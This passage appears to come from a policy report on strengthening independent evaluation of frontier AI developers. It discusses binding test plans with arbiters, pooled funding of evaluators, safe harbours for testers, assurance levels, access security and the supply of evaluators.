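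Several of these measures rely on independent verification organisations, which are expert bodies that a public authority licenses to check AI systems. A licence establishes that an evaluator is competent, but on its own it leaves the developer free to decide what to show the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that such an evaluator would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

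A more extensive proposal would require the evaluator to write a plan before testing starts, naming the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. An oversight body would check that the requests are proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides could not agree, an arbiter would make a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms.

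Had this applied to the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, Apollo would have listed the records it needed for each of its four claims before anyone announced the pilot. OpenAI could have offered part of one model's training instead, and an arbiter would have decided whether that was enough. If evidence was still missing, Apollo could have issued a formal finding of insufficient evidence, so OpenAI would have gained little by withholding records.

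Trade secrets are the obvious difficulty, because an arbiter could order a company to reveal its most valuable methods to outsiders. Kalkar and colleagues propose controlled reading environments, confidentiality agreements and revoking the licence of any evaluator that mishandles information. Normally, only the company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result, scope and limitations. This protects secrets reasonably well, but it leaves outside readers in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic, except that a public authority would have seen the evidence.

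The arbiter would also have to judge whether an evaluator needs, for example, the graders from one training stage. Few people outside the companies and the evaluators could do that, and the institutions in this design do not yet exist.

### Pooled funding

A licensed evaluator may still depend on the developer it evaluates for its income. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would charge developers a fee and put the money into a common fund. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. The US already funds other oversight in similar ways. Drug companies have paid fees to fund the review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors.

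Under the fund, the developer would no longer control payment or choose the evaluator. It would therefore lose the most direct way to punish a critical report, which is to hire someone else next time. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports combining central payment, assigned evaluators and repeat tests, but it does not support pooled payment by itself.

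A fund could make evaluators dependent on a single payer. An evaluator that offends OpenAI today can still work with Anthropic and Google, but if one administrator paid for every evaluation, offending it could put the evaluator out of business. Politicians could also pressure the administrator to favour evaluators who share their views about AI. The proposed safeguards are annual audits of the fund and a separate public body to approve its budget. Assigning qualified evaluators at random, as the Gujarat researchers did, would help more because it would leave the administrator less discretion to abuse.

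Companies could set up a fund without a law requiring it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

### Safe harbour for testers

Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who test released models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, not to punish testing in good faith.

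The EU code protects evaluators who receive access after a model's release. Signatories may not retaliate against them legally or technically for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

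These conditions address the worry that attackers would pose as researchers. It is harder to decide who should be liable when a careless test harms someone. Brundage and colleagues want targeted safe harbours that apply only to testers who follow established best practice, so that victims can still hold someone responsible. The draft of the Great American AI Act gave licensed evaluators broader protection, with immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That could protect an evaluator that carelessly leaked a dangerous model.

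A safe harbour removes little of the pressure on groups that test unreleased models, because it does not oblige developers to invite them back.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more non-public material and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

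The assurance levels describe what a reader may conclude, unlike the Access Levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. A published assurance rating would therefore make it harder for a company to present a three-day test as a thorough audit. The rating would give the evaluator no rights, but it could create demand for better access if governments bought only from companies with a sufficiently high rating. Brundage and colleagues suggest something close to this for public procurement.

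Companies may do the minimum needed to earn a rating, and auditors may compete by rating generously. Brundage and colleagues expect both problems and recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would help if this body could inspect the redacted evidence behind a rating, because the public could not.

### Leaks

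Almost every remedy requires developers to give more outsiders closer access to valuable models. This is a serious security concern, as attackers have already stolen one of METR's access keys. But developers can also use security as an excuse to refuse requests that carry little risk.

Hurel and colleagues offer a way to tell the two apart. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they made a matrix that rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and training data. They match the risks with controls and state whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each control. The controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

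If an evaluator asks to read raw traces for 20 days, a developer using the matrix would have to name the risk, such as a rival using leaked traces to copy the model's abilities, and explain why a reading room at its own offices would not be enough. That explanation is more useful to the evaluator than a general refusal, and it gives an arbiter or regulator something specific to review. Without an arbiter or regulator, the developer still decides which risks are acceptable. The matrix's ratings are also indicative judgements that a cautious company could dispute.

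Other industries manage comparable risks. Charnock and colleagues mention accounts that expire automatically, supervised document rooms and logs of every file an auditor opens. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines safeguards for remote evaluations that protect both the evaluator and the developer's model. Most of these measures suit traces and training records better than weights, but few propensity tests need an evaluator to hold a copy of the weights.

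### Too few evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, says that few organisations can carry out outside evaluations rigorously and securely. It describes an approach in which developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. If the law required more evaluations than good evaluators could carry out, weak evaluators would do the rest.

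A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is manageable for any single risk. If ten developers, the middle of the range that the drafters of the EU code had in mind, each released four major models a year, there would be 40 models to evaluate. A team working 220 days a year could do 11 evaluations of 20 business days each, so four teams could cover loss of control. The real number would be higher because releases cluster, teams need time to build new scenarios, and a second opinion is valuable, but it would still be closer to ten teams than to a hundred.

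The think tank interface argued that the rules could help create these teams, because a reliable requirement would give new organisations the certainty to enter the market. It wanted the EU code to require outside assessment by default and to exempt a developer only after a four-week search for evaluators had failed. The final code came close to this, giving a call open for 20 business days as an example of a search. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that developers would have reason to trust unfamiliar ones.

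Creating more teams would not by itself make them independent. Kalkar and colleagues point out that today's evaluators overlap heavily with the staff of frontier companies and often hold the same views about which risks matter. Many new evaluators would probably come from those companies too, at least at first, because that is where people learn how frontier models are trained. Cooling-off periods would make these evaluators more independent but would also leave fewer of them available.
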